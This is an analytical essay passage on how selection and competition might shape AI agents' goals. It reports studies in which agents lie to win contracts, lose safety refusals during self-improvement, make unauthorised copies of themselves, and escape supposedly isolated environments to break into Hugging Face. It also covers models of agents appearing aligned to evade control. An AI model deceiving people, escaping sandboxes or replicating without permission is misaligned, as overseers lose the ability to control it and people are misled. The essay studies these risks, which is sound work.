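The token market also lost most of its founding lineages, and in eight of its ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition, although both conditions replaced about two agents per round. Each new agent inherited its whole prompt from one parent, so any useless instructions in that founder's prompt could have spread along with the useful ones, as useless genes can in bacteria that rarely exchange DNA.

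### What the token market removed

The agents in the token market stopped showing their working. Their evolved prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations". The researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent that wrote nothing down had to multiply five-digit numbers in one step. Token use correlated strongly with accuracy across all 1,751 agents (*r* = 0.82), and almost as strongly in the neutral condition. Selection for short answers therefore reduced accuracy, although the market did not reward wrong answers.

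The work that disappeared used resources and earned no reward. The saving came from no longer performing a behaviour, as it did in the *Salmonella* mutants that stopped running their flagella.

Pressure to save storage played no part, because only the tokens that agents wrote counted against them, not those in their prompts. A prompt of 10,000 words was no harder to keep than one of ten. The original prompt had only two sentences and didn't ask for any working, so the instructions not to write any were additions, and they made the agents do less.

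Pilgrim and colleagues also didn't measure goals, so their experiment didn't directly test whether selection favours simple ones. It does show that selection can remove useful behaviour within 25 rounds, in a population of only 20, without any agent planning it. A market that charged for tokens and checked the answers might well have preserved the working.

### Honesty in front of an audience

Many AI agents have instructions to be honest, which can be a disadvantage when a false claim would win a customer. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on writing sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or news article they were given. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained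 the model on the messages the majority preferred. Selection therefore acted on messages and changed the model's weights, while the instructions stayed the same.

The table shows how often another model flagged problems in the messages before and after training. These figures are for a version of the training that also used the audience's comments.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
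| Unsupported figures in speeches | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Unsupported figures in posts | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% |

Most of the rates rose, but from a low starting point. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13. The trained model's pitches beat the untrained model's only about 50.5% of the time, so it is hard to argue that misrepresentation spread because it won customers. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the change came from the training itself.

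Real people preferred Llama's trained pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56%). When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misrepresentation and populism rose again on average. The rate of unsupported figures in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Competition for an audience seems to make messages somewhat less honest, but most messages in these experiments still followed the instruction to be faithful.

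In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents built on six models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, and a simulated client chose a winner from the public bids alone. After a session, the agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions didn't mention deception, win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of turns containing a false claim rose in every model, for example from 64% to 78% in GPT-5.

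However, these agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions even before they rewrote their instructions, so their honesty had little room to decline. The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. The experiment can't establish this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no agent replaced another.

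The comparison with honest agents is also weak. Ying and colleagues guided some agents towards honesty, and one built on Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. But two of the models guided this way, including Gemini, made over five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without that guidance. Their false claims appeared in a smaller share of turns, but the agents were hardly honest. The experiment is better evidence that agents revise their instructions towards whatever wins than that truthful agents can't compete.

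### Copying the better-paid

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing goals. The study simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that followed either a "Collective" instruction, to act for the good of the group, or a "Selfish" one. Three language models had written strategies for each instruction in advance and turned them into code. The assistants played one of three games in which individuals can gain at the group's expense.

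After every four games, each user compared scores with a randomly chosen peer and sometimes copied that peer's choice of model and instruction. The chance of copying was

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*b* − *a*)))

where *a* is the user's own score and *b* is the peer's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and copied one with the largest possible lead 73% of the time. Random changes to the model or instruction kept some variety in the population. The researchers ran each simulation for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times.

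| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Group welfare, groups of 4 | Group welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Group welfare is measured here on a scale where 0% is the lowest possible total payoff and 100% is the highest. In large groups, the Selfish instruction took over in all three games and left nearly everyone worse off.

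Group size matters in the shared-fund game because the game doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the players. Someone who contributes one unit has a net loss of 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point out that small groups sometimes consist entirely of Collective users, who then earn more than users in other groups and attract imitators. With 64 players, this almost never happens by chance.

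The Selfish instruction is close to a lean objective, because instructions are copied when they earn a higher personal payoff. The Collective instruction adds concern for others, which lowers an agent's own payoff in large groups. In small groups, concern for others partly made up for this loss and persisted. The two instructions differed by only a word, such as "altruistic" or "selfish", so length doesn't explain why the Collective instruction lost. The simulation included only these two attitudes, so it can't show whether selection would produce a lean goal from a wider range.

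### Do evolved prompts get shorter?

Evidence on prompt length comes mainly from automatic prompt optimisers, which repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the versions that score best on a set of tasks. *GEPA* (2025) describes an optimiser in which a language model reads records of an agent's successes and failures and proposes changes to the prompt. The resulting prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from an earlier optimiser, MIPROv2.

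GEPA's prompts are shorter than MIPROv2's because MIPROv2 fills its prompts with worked examples, which take up far more space than instructions. GEPA's prompts can still grow as they evolve. *GEPA* traces the ancestry of a prompt for protecting private information, in which each refinement adds detail. *Beyond the Answer* (2026), which applied the same optimiser to science and mathematics problems, found that the final prompt was about twice as long as the first. Much of the new text was specialist knowledge and warnings about common mistakes.

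*ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompt lengths on seven sets of tasks. The starting prompts averaged 214 characters, and the final prompts from the GEPA optimiser averaged 1,878. The paper's own optimiser can merge overlapping rules and remove rules that cause errors, and it selects the shorter of two equally good prompts. Its prompts averaged 1,004 characters and were 74.7% accurate, compared with 70.9% for GEPA's. About half the length of GEPA's prompts was therefore unnecessary for that level of accuracy. Even the shorter prompts were nearly five times as long as the starting prompts, which were deliberately poor and so left plenty of useful material to add.

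*Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) found that on a question-answering task, the prompt kept getting longer after most of the improvement had occurred. This looks like the bloat in evolved computer programs.

Prompts can also lose useful content without any selection for brevity. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that accumulated notes, which a language model rewrote in full at every step. At step 60 the notes contained 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no notes. This loss is closer to a huge accidental deletion than to streamlining, because nobody had chosen the shorter notes for working better.

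The same paper cites earlier work in which optimisers for writing software tests kept producing short, generic instructions that left out important details. To avoid both problems, its method keeps notes as separate items, adds new ones without rewriting the rest, and removes duplicates. On tasks that involve operating everyday apps, agents with these longer notes succeeded 59.4% of the time, and agents with GEPA's prompts 46.4%.

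Zhang, Hu and colleagues criticize GEPA's prompts as too brief, while Liu and colleagues find them too long. Both can be right, because the best length depends on the task. For question answering, Liu and colleagues matched GEPA's accuracy with a prompt about a third as long, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues agree that such tasks often need only brief instructions.

Long prompts are also becoming cheaper to keep, because a provider can store the results of processing a repeated prompt and reuse them. In one of Zhang, Hu and colleagues' tests, this cut the bill for input tokens by 82.6%. It does not reduce the cost of acting on the instructions in the prompt.

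### Which instructions change and which disappear

Selection on prompts seems to change practical advice most. *KernelFoundry* (2026) evolved prompts for writing fast GPU code. The sections on strategies and common pitfalls changed most often, while those on general philosophy and analysis stayed fairly stable. Stability alone doesn't show that a section is useful, since little may have prompted the optimiser to edit it.

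New content can also help a prompt's descendants survive. *SePO* (2026) evolved the instructions of an agent that improves prompts. The best version had gained warnings against edits that damage working behaviour. The paper attributes these warnings to a rule that rejected any new version scoring below its parent. The warnings are lean content because they help later versions avoid rejection.

Safety behaviour often has no such advantage. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) optimised the sequence of steps an agent follows when writing code, scoring it only on coding performance. After 20 rounds, the agent's refusal rate on a test of harmful coding requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the new sequence looked harmless and just combined three independent attempts at each task. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), the refusal rates of three models fell from 96–99% to 70–75%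 over 500 steps of self-improvement.

Refusals may have declined because something that improved performance also weakened them, as with accuracy in the token market. They may also have eroded because nothing in the scoring protected them. The similar decline across three models makes pure chance unlikely, but separating selection from a bias in how the models change would require a neutral condition.

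Developers can protect content in prompts by eliminating variants that lose it. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes an optimiser that treats business rules as fixed. It discards prompts that break the rules or gives those prompts a fitness of zero, however well they perform otherwise. A rule can then persist without improving the agent's answers, much as toxin–antitoxin genes persist by harming cells that lose them.

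## Would AI agents evolve by natural selection?

In the experiments with language-model agents, researchers set the criteria for copying agents and removed those that didn't meet them. Outside an experiment, a population evolves by natural selection if it meets three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: its members differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring each member leaves. A population can meet these conditions without DNA and without any member wanting to reproduce. The online essay *Darwin's LLMs* applies them to language models.

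### How far AI systems meet the conditions

AI agents have plenty of variation, since developers keep releasing new versions and anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it or give it new instructions. Heredity is looser than in bacteria, because a new model can start from fresh weights and still inherit much of its predecessor's training data and methods, or learn from its predecessor's answers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) therefore treats a model family or training recipe as a lineage, and one cycle of training and deployment as a generation. It estimates that a cycle takes three months to a year.

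Models also differ in how often they are copied, because people run more copies of the ones they find useful. Some research systems automate the whole cycle of variation and selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on coding tasks. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve solutions to problems, and Lo and Zhao describe systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine as extending this approach to agents.

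AI systems therefore meet all the conditions at least loosely, but selection among them may still be weak. A variant that leaves 1% more copies per generation needs about 920 generations to go from 1% to 99% of a population, which would take 230 years at three months per generation. A variant that leaves 50% more copies needs 23 generations, or about six years. If only 50 model families compete, the 1/*Ne* rule also implies that selection cannot act on differences in copying rate below 2%, even if each family has millions of running copies. Prompts can evolve much faster, since a generation may take only minutes, and the token market changed its agents' behaviour within 25 rounds.

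Agents that copied themselves would no longer need people to produce each generation. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite work in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt and models exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies of themselves. They add that evolution didn't produce this ability. For a lineage to evolve, its copies would also have to keep finding computers to run on and keep passing on new differences, while people tried to delete them.

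### Breeders and ecosystems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition among developers already selects for undesirable traits. Companies and militaries are under pressure to hand more work to AI agents, and Hendrycks expects the agents that succeed to deceive people and gain power, even if nobody wants that.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that selection doesn't always produce selfishness. They compare present AI to domestic animals. Companies, customers and regulators prefer helpful, obedient systems, so selection may favour docility. But they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went feral, meaning that they reproduced without human supervision.

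In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect ecosystems to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, because even very simple digital replicators evolve these. Tierra's parasites are an example.

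The dispute is mostly about how long people can keep control of selection, as breeders do with animals. Breeders chose traits such as coat colour that didn't affect their control over the animals, but *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says developers select for cognitive ability, which could help an AI system escape control. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs now far surpass the best human players but are no harder to control.

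Chess programs are a weak comparison because they can only choose chess moves, while agents that write and run code have more options. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents, each in a supposedly isolated environment, found a shared system and turned it into a message board. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents refused or held back, and nothing indicates that natural selection produced this behaviour. But the episode is evidence against the idea that greater ability does not make AI harder to control.

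Müller and colleagues also object that nobody breeds AI centrally. Once a model's weights are public, hobbyists, platforms and criminals can all modify it and choose which versions to copy. Boudry replies that thousands of separate breeders also produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and that their different preferences make it less likely that every lineage will turn selfish. If a platform chooses agents that keep people hooked, Boudry attributes the harm to the platform's aims. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't determine which traits spread. If flattery keeps customers, agents that flatter will be copied more, whether or not the customers count as breeders.

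Both sides agree that imperfect attempts to eliminate feral agents would select for those hardest to remove, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary for the journal *PNAS*. Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026 that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a trial of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but points out that dog breeders also worked without understanding genetics. Unlike a dog breeder, however, a developer may run millions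 of copies of a model before anyone notices the fault.

They also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that a language model's false statements aren't deception in the biological sense, because the model's future copying doesn't depend on whether anyone believes them. Müller and colleagues think deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry's distinction is useful, but developers can easily make a model's future copying depend on whether people believe it. In El and Zou's experiment, the messages that persuaded an audience became the training material for the next version of the model.

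Müller and colleagues want regulation before the danger is obvious. Boudry objects that excessive caution has done harm before, for instance by holding back nuclear power, but supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without measurable thresholds. They would assess both the model and the whole system around it.

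### Selecting on imperfect tests

Even careful breeders can select only on what they measure. In the simulation described earlier, where models inherit sets of beliefs, each belief affects both a model's score in alignment testing and its real value in use, but only the score determines how much the model contributes to the next generation.

Suppose a harmless belief scores 1.0 on a test and a harmful one looks slightly better and scores 1.1. If a model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, the ratio of harmful to harmless models rises by 10% per generation. Starting at 1% of the population, the harmful belief reaches 99% in about 96 generations. Improving the test so that the harmful belief scores 1.01 delays this to about 920 generations. To stop the harmful belief from spreading, the test has to give the harmless belief the higher score.

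*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that design their own successors. At first, people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. Selection then favours deception if it raises a lineage's share above what it would receive for its real usefulness.

### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao assume that AI lineages compete, and ask when selection would preserve behaviour that helps people. In their model, an "aligned" copy uses a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to humans, while a "self-directed" copy uses everything for replication. Alignment therefore reduces a copy's immediate replication, and making humanity better off isn't enough for it to survive. If people become richer and run more AI of every kind, self-directed lineages gain as much as aligned ones without giving up resources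 to serve humans.

Aligned copies need a reward that their competitors don't get. Let *s* be the probability that people reward an aligned copy, and 1 − *s* the probability that they reward a self-directed copy by mistake. The reward, *B*, is a fraction of what a copy normally produces. Selection favours full alignment when

*r* × *B* ≥ *c*, where *r* = 2*s* − 1

Suppose alignment takes 10% of a copy's resources and people judge correctly 90% of the time. Then *r* is 0.8, and the reward has to be at least 12.5%. At that level, an aligned copy ends up with 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.125 times the normal output and a self-directed one with 1 + 0.1 × 0.125, both of which equal 1.0125. If people are right only 60% of the time, the reward has to be 50%. If they are right only half the time, no reward is large enough. Lo and Zhao compare the condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping a relative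 evolves if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost.

Some alignment can survive without such rewards. Copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all, and people may prefer to restore copies that have been helpful. If the chance of such a failure is *p* per generation, the fastest-growing lineage has an aligned share of

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/*r*

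Here *a* is how many copies an agent can restore by itself after a failure, and *h* is how many more it gets if people help. The formula applies when *s* is above one half, and a negative result means no alignment. The *p*/*c* term is the value of alignment as insurance. The rest of the formula is what a self-directed lineage gets without being aligned, through people's mistakes and its own ability to recover.

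With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, the aligned share works out as follows:

| How often people judge correctly | No self-restoration | *a* is a tenth of *h* | *a* is a quarter of *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 20% in the top row is a compromise between surviving failures and growing quickly between them. If people restore only aligned copies, a lineage with no aligned copies dies out at the first failure, while a fully aligned lineage survives but grows slowly between failures. Suppose each self-directed copy leaves 1.5 copies in a normal generation, and each restored copy leaves one after a failure. In the long run, the lineage with 20% alignment then grows by about 41% per generation, and the fully aligned one by 34%.

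The table also shows how easily this protection fails. Lo and Zhao find that if agents can put resources into their own recovery, selection can switch abruptly from helping people to self-repair once self-repair takes fewer resources for the same protection. A growing AI population has a similar effect, because people have to spread their limited ability to restore agents over more of them. People may also stop judging agents carefully, since it takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Heavy penalties don't reliably solve the problem, because if people judge imperfectly, agents may gain more by appearing aligned or evading control. Any alignment that persists may be too little for humans to survive alongside a growing AI population.

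The insurance argument also assumes that copies in a lineage choose independently. If they all act together, the lineage can't protect itself by mixing the two behaviours. With the same losses, 95% accuracy and no self-restoration, the fastest-growing lineage would never help people, rather than helping them 15% of the time. This is a serious limitation, because copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to behave alike.

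### Matching what earns copies

Brennan and colleagues consider agents that sometimes have to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Suppose that in 80% of generations, only copies that chose the task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only copies that followed the rule do. All copies face the same conditions at the same time. If each successful copy leaves two, the results are:

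| Share of copies choosing the task | Average chance that a copy reproduces | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | Extinct after five generations on average |
| 95% | 77% | 5% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

An individual copy has the best chance of reproducing if it always chooses the task over the rule, but a lineage whose copies all do this dies out the first time the rule matters. The lineage grows fastest when its copies make each choice in proportion to how often that choice leads to more copies. Good conduct that usually lowers a copy's chance of reproducing can therefore persist even if it helps only occasionally. When breaking the rule never leads to more copies, the fastest-growing lineage never breaks it.

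A designer usually won't know these frequencies in advance. The designer could give the agent fixed weights for the task and the rule, but then a valuable enough task can outweigh the rule even where people never reward breaking it. Brennan and colleagues instead consider an agent that learns from what people reward, which they call socialization. For example, the agent might start with a count of one for each option, add one to an option's count whenever it earns a reward, and choose in proportion to the counts. After people have rewarded the rule 100 times in a row, the agent chooses the task about 1% of the time. If later training rewards only the task, that share rises to about 10% after 10 rounds and 50% after 100.

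More experience with people makes the learned behaviour harder to reverse, but an agent that forgets old experience loses this protection faster. A built-in prohibition can't wear away, but it also can't adapt if it is mistaken. Brennan and colleagues found that training targets and memory also mattered in small neural networks, but they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

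Exact matching depends on the harshest selection, in which copies that make the wrong choice leave no copies of themselves. Brennan and colleagues note that the best mixture can change under milder selection, and the change can be drastic. Suppose a copy that chooses right still leaves two copies, but one that chooses wrong leaves one instead of none. The fastest-growing lineage then always chooses the task, even though following the rule is better in a fifth of all generations.

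## Would competition strip agents of costly goals?

Selection can preserve an AI lineage's habit of helping people if people reward it accurately enough. Many other goals would have no such reward, and a more general argument holds that competition would remove them. It has four premises:

1. Agents leave copies that inherit their goals, with some differences.
2. Goal content that doesn't serve copying has a cost.
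3. The cost is large enough for selection to act on.
4. Nothing repays the cost or protects the goal.

If all four are true, agents with lean objectives should spread until they make up nearly the whole population.

### Why some people expect it

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagined a population of AIs and uploads, which are human minds running as software. Some would spend part of their resources on love, art, play and other things they value for their own sake, while others would spend everything on work and reproduction. Such a population could double in days, so it would soon grow until resources barely supported it. Uploads that took time off could then make fewer copies of themselves. In one scenario, the survivors do nothing but repetitive work. In another, uploads hire more efficient outside software to perform more and more of their mental functions, until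 no conscious mind is left. Bostrom doesn't claim that either will happen, but he argues that past progress is a poor reason for ruling them out.

Humans look like a counterexample, since they evolved through competition but often choose to have fewer children than they could support. Bostrom argues that human desires evolved under older conditions and haven't adapted to current ones. People also reproduce slowly, so the economy has grown faster than the population. Software that copies itself almost instantly would use up any surplus much sooner.

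In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished this worry from the more familiar one about arms races. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less, so an enforceable agreement would help both. Such an agreement doesn't help against an agent that wants what the others are trying to avoid. Carlsmith's example is "locusts", agents that value only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy's resources lets an agent reach the next galaxy 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would join a pact against this because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but a locust has no other use for the galaxy and so no reason to join.

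Locusts have a nearly lean objective. Carlsmith thinks competition could also gradually push agents toward one, if those that value power or growth for its own sake have an advantage over those that value it only as a means.

### Where different goals would come from

Computers can copy software exactly, and Bostrom accepts that advanced agents could almost eliminate copying errors. Error-correcting codes can find and repair changed bits. Designers could also encrypt a replicator's instructions so that nearly any random change would destroy it instead of producing a working variant. With these methods, an agent could protect its goals far better than a bacterium can protect its genes.

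Goals can still change in other ways, as agents learn, gain new abilities and exchange components, and Bostrom points out that the combined effects may be hard to predict. Preventing all such change might require a completely static society. The first population would probably contain a range of goals anyway, since some people would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves.

Selection can spread a lean objective even if very few agents have it at first. If one lineage in a million has a lean objective and leaves 10% more copies per generation than the rest, its descendants make up half the population after about 145 generations. The premise that agents inherit different goals is therefore plausible for any large, open population, but much less plausible where one developer makes every copy and checks what it does.

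### What a goal costs

Storing a goal may take no extra resources. A bacterium's genome gets shorter when it loses a gene, but a neural network has a fixed number of weights, so its file is the same size whether or not training has given it a goal such as making paperclips. The pressure on an agent's goals must therefore come mainly from the burden of acting on them, which depends on how much the agent does to pursue a goal and when.

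An agent can reduce the competitive disadvantage of its goals by waiting to act on them. Carlsmith discusses what Paul Christiano calls the "strategy-stealing assumption", that agents with good values can adopt whatever strategy works for their rivals. For example, an agent that wants to maximise happiness could gather resources exactly as a paperclip maximiser would, and differ only in how it eventually used them.

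Suppose two lineages start out equal in number, and one uses 10% of its resources pursuing its goal in every generation. After 50 generations, that lineage makes up about 0.5% of the population. If it only stores the goal, using a millionth of its resources, it still makes up almost exactly half after 50 generations, and would take about 700,000 generations to fall to a third.

Some writers on space colonisation argue on these grounds that agents who want to fill the universe with happy lives could expand almost as fast as agents who want only to expand. The first group could settle every reachable galaxy before starting to create happy lives. The expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies are reachable, so the race would end before a tiny difference in speed mattered much.

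Waiting works only if the competition ends or eases, since otherwise the agent never gets to act on its goal. The agent also has to keep what it has gathered, and Carlsmith is wary of confident claims that defence will be easier than attack in space. A locust may also have a lasting advantage, if burning resources that a patient agent wants to save lets it grow faster. The effect of that advantage depends as much on how long the competition lasts as on the advantage's size. With a 1% advantage per generation, the locust would reduce the patient agent's share from half to 27% after 100 generations, and to about 0.005% after 1,000.

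An agent can't postpone acting on some values until the competition is over. An agent that refuses to lie has to refuse during the competition, even when lying would help. An agent that cares about suffering can't adopt a winning strategy that causes a great deal of it. Carlsmith also mentions agents that have to protect frail humans, or that stop to reflect while their rivals press ahead. Waiting therefore protects goals about how to use resources much better than it protects rules about how to get them.

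*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a paperclip goal burdens an agent even when the agent has postponed acting on it, because the agent has to keep working out what "paperclip" refers to as its understanding of physics changes. A rival that values intelligence or power directly might avoid some of that work. The essay accepts that a paperclip maximiser could do science and gather resources for the time being, but doubts that its motives would survive many changes in its understanding of physics.

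Lean goals also need interpreting, which weakens this argument. An agent that wants only to be copied has to decide what counts as a copy once it can retrain itself, merge with another agent or pass on only some of its abilities. Intelligence also needs interpreting as a goal, because it isn't a simple physical quantity. Paperclips may still take more work to track, but the essay doesn't estimate how much more.

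### Whether selection can act on the cost

A paperclip maximiser that spent one minute a day checking that its definition of a paperclip had not changed would use 0.07% of its time on the check. With an effective population size of 10 million, selection could easily act on a burden of that size. With 50 independent lineages, the 1/*Ne* rule puts the threshold for selection at 2%, nearly 30 times the burden, so the goal's survival would depend on chance.

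Running a million copies of one model doesn't lower the threshold. If the copies have the same weights and instructions, selection can't favor one over another, and if the developer withdraws the model, they all disappear. *Ne* may be smaller still if developers build each generation from one successful predecessor. Any other goals that predecessor had would then spread along with its useful traits, as useless instructions could have done in the token market. Copies with different prompts or memories could form a larger population, but only if they passed those differences on.

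Selection on AI goals is therefore likely to be coarse while there are only a few dozen lineages. It could remove a goal that takes 20% of an agent's resources, but many small preferences would persist or vanish by chance. That would change if millions of agents with different goals were reproducing independently.

### Goals that pay

Competition may preserve a goal that users pay for, much as natural selection preserves a useful gene. An agent that cares about explaining things clearly may use more computing time than its rivals and still be copied more, because customers prefer its work. But Carlsmith points out that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them. If AI agents came to control most of the money, they would be the main customers, and pleasing people might no longer earn much.

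Some valued traits might also come automatically with useful ones. Carlsmith raises the possibility that any agent able to model itself and the world is conscious to some degree. Nobody knows whether this is true, but if it is, competition couldn't remove consciousness without also removing abilities that agents need.

In a December 2025 talk, Beren Millidge argued that competition can produce the values people fear losing. Human affection, fairness and anger at cheats evolved under intense competition, because a group that cooperates can beat individuals who don't. Suppose an agent earns 3 units each time it deals fairly with a partner. A cheat earns 5 the first time but only 1 in each later meeting, because the partner no longer trusts it. Their totals are equal after two meetings, and the fair agent is ahead from the third on.

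Millidge lists conditions for this to work. Agents must have roughly equal power, have something to gain from each other, and remember who cheated. They must also find it too hard to calculate the best moment to cheat, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing. AIs might not meet these conditions. One could become far more powerful than the others, or they could become so good at calculating that general rules were no longer useful.

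Several people who commented on the talk objected that cooperating because it is useful is different from caring about a partner. An agent with a simple goal can also keep its promises, as long as this gets it copied more. The objection seems right, because Millidge's argument gives a reason to think that agents with simple goals needn't be brutal, but a weaker reason to think that agents would keep values that don't help them get copied. The partners also needn't include humans, who may have little to offer.

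Real concern for others could still benefit an agent if other agents could detect it. Millidge suggests that AIs may be able to read one another's internal workings. If an agent could see that its partner truly valued fairness, it could trust that partner even in a one-time deal, where a calculating partner would cheat. The extra deals might then make up for what the fair agent lost by not cheating. Bostrom raises a similar possibility for alliances. If agents could prove that their commitments were permanent, the winning side in a conflict might include some that still valued love and art, and their allies could never turn on them.

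Bostrom is less hopeful that costly displays will survive. Many animal ornaments are worth the resources they use because they attract mates, but software doesn't need mates. An agent could instead prove its quality by letting an auditor inspect it.

### Protection from competition

People or agents could also protect costly goals by changing what gets an agent copied. Bostrom suggests taxing the more efficient types of agent and subsidising those that still do worthwhile things. If worthwhile activities take up 10% of an agent's resources, a 10% tax on its rivals removes its disadvantage.

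Bostrom doubts that a free market would do this on its own. Many people might want happy, playful minds to exist in the distant future, but each could leave others to pay for them. A single country that imposed the tax would fall behind countries that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution for long. Carlsmith agrees that the best futures probably require limits on locust-like agents, but warns that the power to enforce those limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

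An agent with a costly goal might also become the singleton. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as a central objection to its own view, because a paperclip maximiser would have to win only once and could then stop rivals from arising. The essay answers that the maximiser would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully predict, all of which take intelligence. That is true, but an agent can use its intelligence for these tasks without giving up paperclips. With no rivals left, selection would no longer favour agents that did give them up. The main danger would be that some of its own copies changed and began reproducing for themselves, which Millidge compares to cancer.

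### Which agents would win

Competition could strip agents of wasteful goals without making them value copying themselves. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that the pursuit of intelligence will win, because intelligence helps in many ways of life, while a trait like a claw helps in only one. It cites humans as weak evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows, since an urge to explore the next valley became an urge to map the universe. But this example also counts against the idea that competition leaves only lean goals, because mapping the universe barely helps people have more children.

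One reader replied to the essay with the example of ants, which are enormously successful without being very intelligent. Small agents that copy themselves quickly and with few resources, and take useful mechanisms from competitors, might beat a few brilliant ones by being fast, numerous and varied. Someone replied that ants aren't competing with people to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt.

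The ant objection is a good one, because an agent with power over a rival's surroundings may not be able to eliminate the rival. People are far more intelligent than bacteria and still struggle with antibiotic resistance. Simple agents could also live off clever ones, as Tierra's parasites did by using longer programs' copying routines. Competition could even select against pursuing intelligence when extra intelligence uses more resources than it brings in. In the token market, agents that stopped working out their answers replaced more accurate ones.

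According to the essay, its argument would be wrong if agents that pursue intelligence routinely lost to agents with narrow, rigid goals in complex environments. A market for multiplication is too simple an environment to show whether this happens.

Millidge also doubts that a single type would take over. Plankton compete intensely in mostly uniform water, yet they are very diverse. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type loses its advantage as it becomes common, for example because its enemies specialise in attacking it. Viruses may have this effect on SAR11 bacteria.

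However, the members of a diverse population can each still be simple. Each SAR11 cell has few genes, although the population as a whole has many. A competitive AI population could likewise contain thousands of kinds of agent, each with little in its goals beyond what its own surroundings reward.

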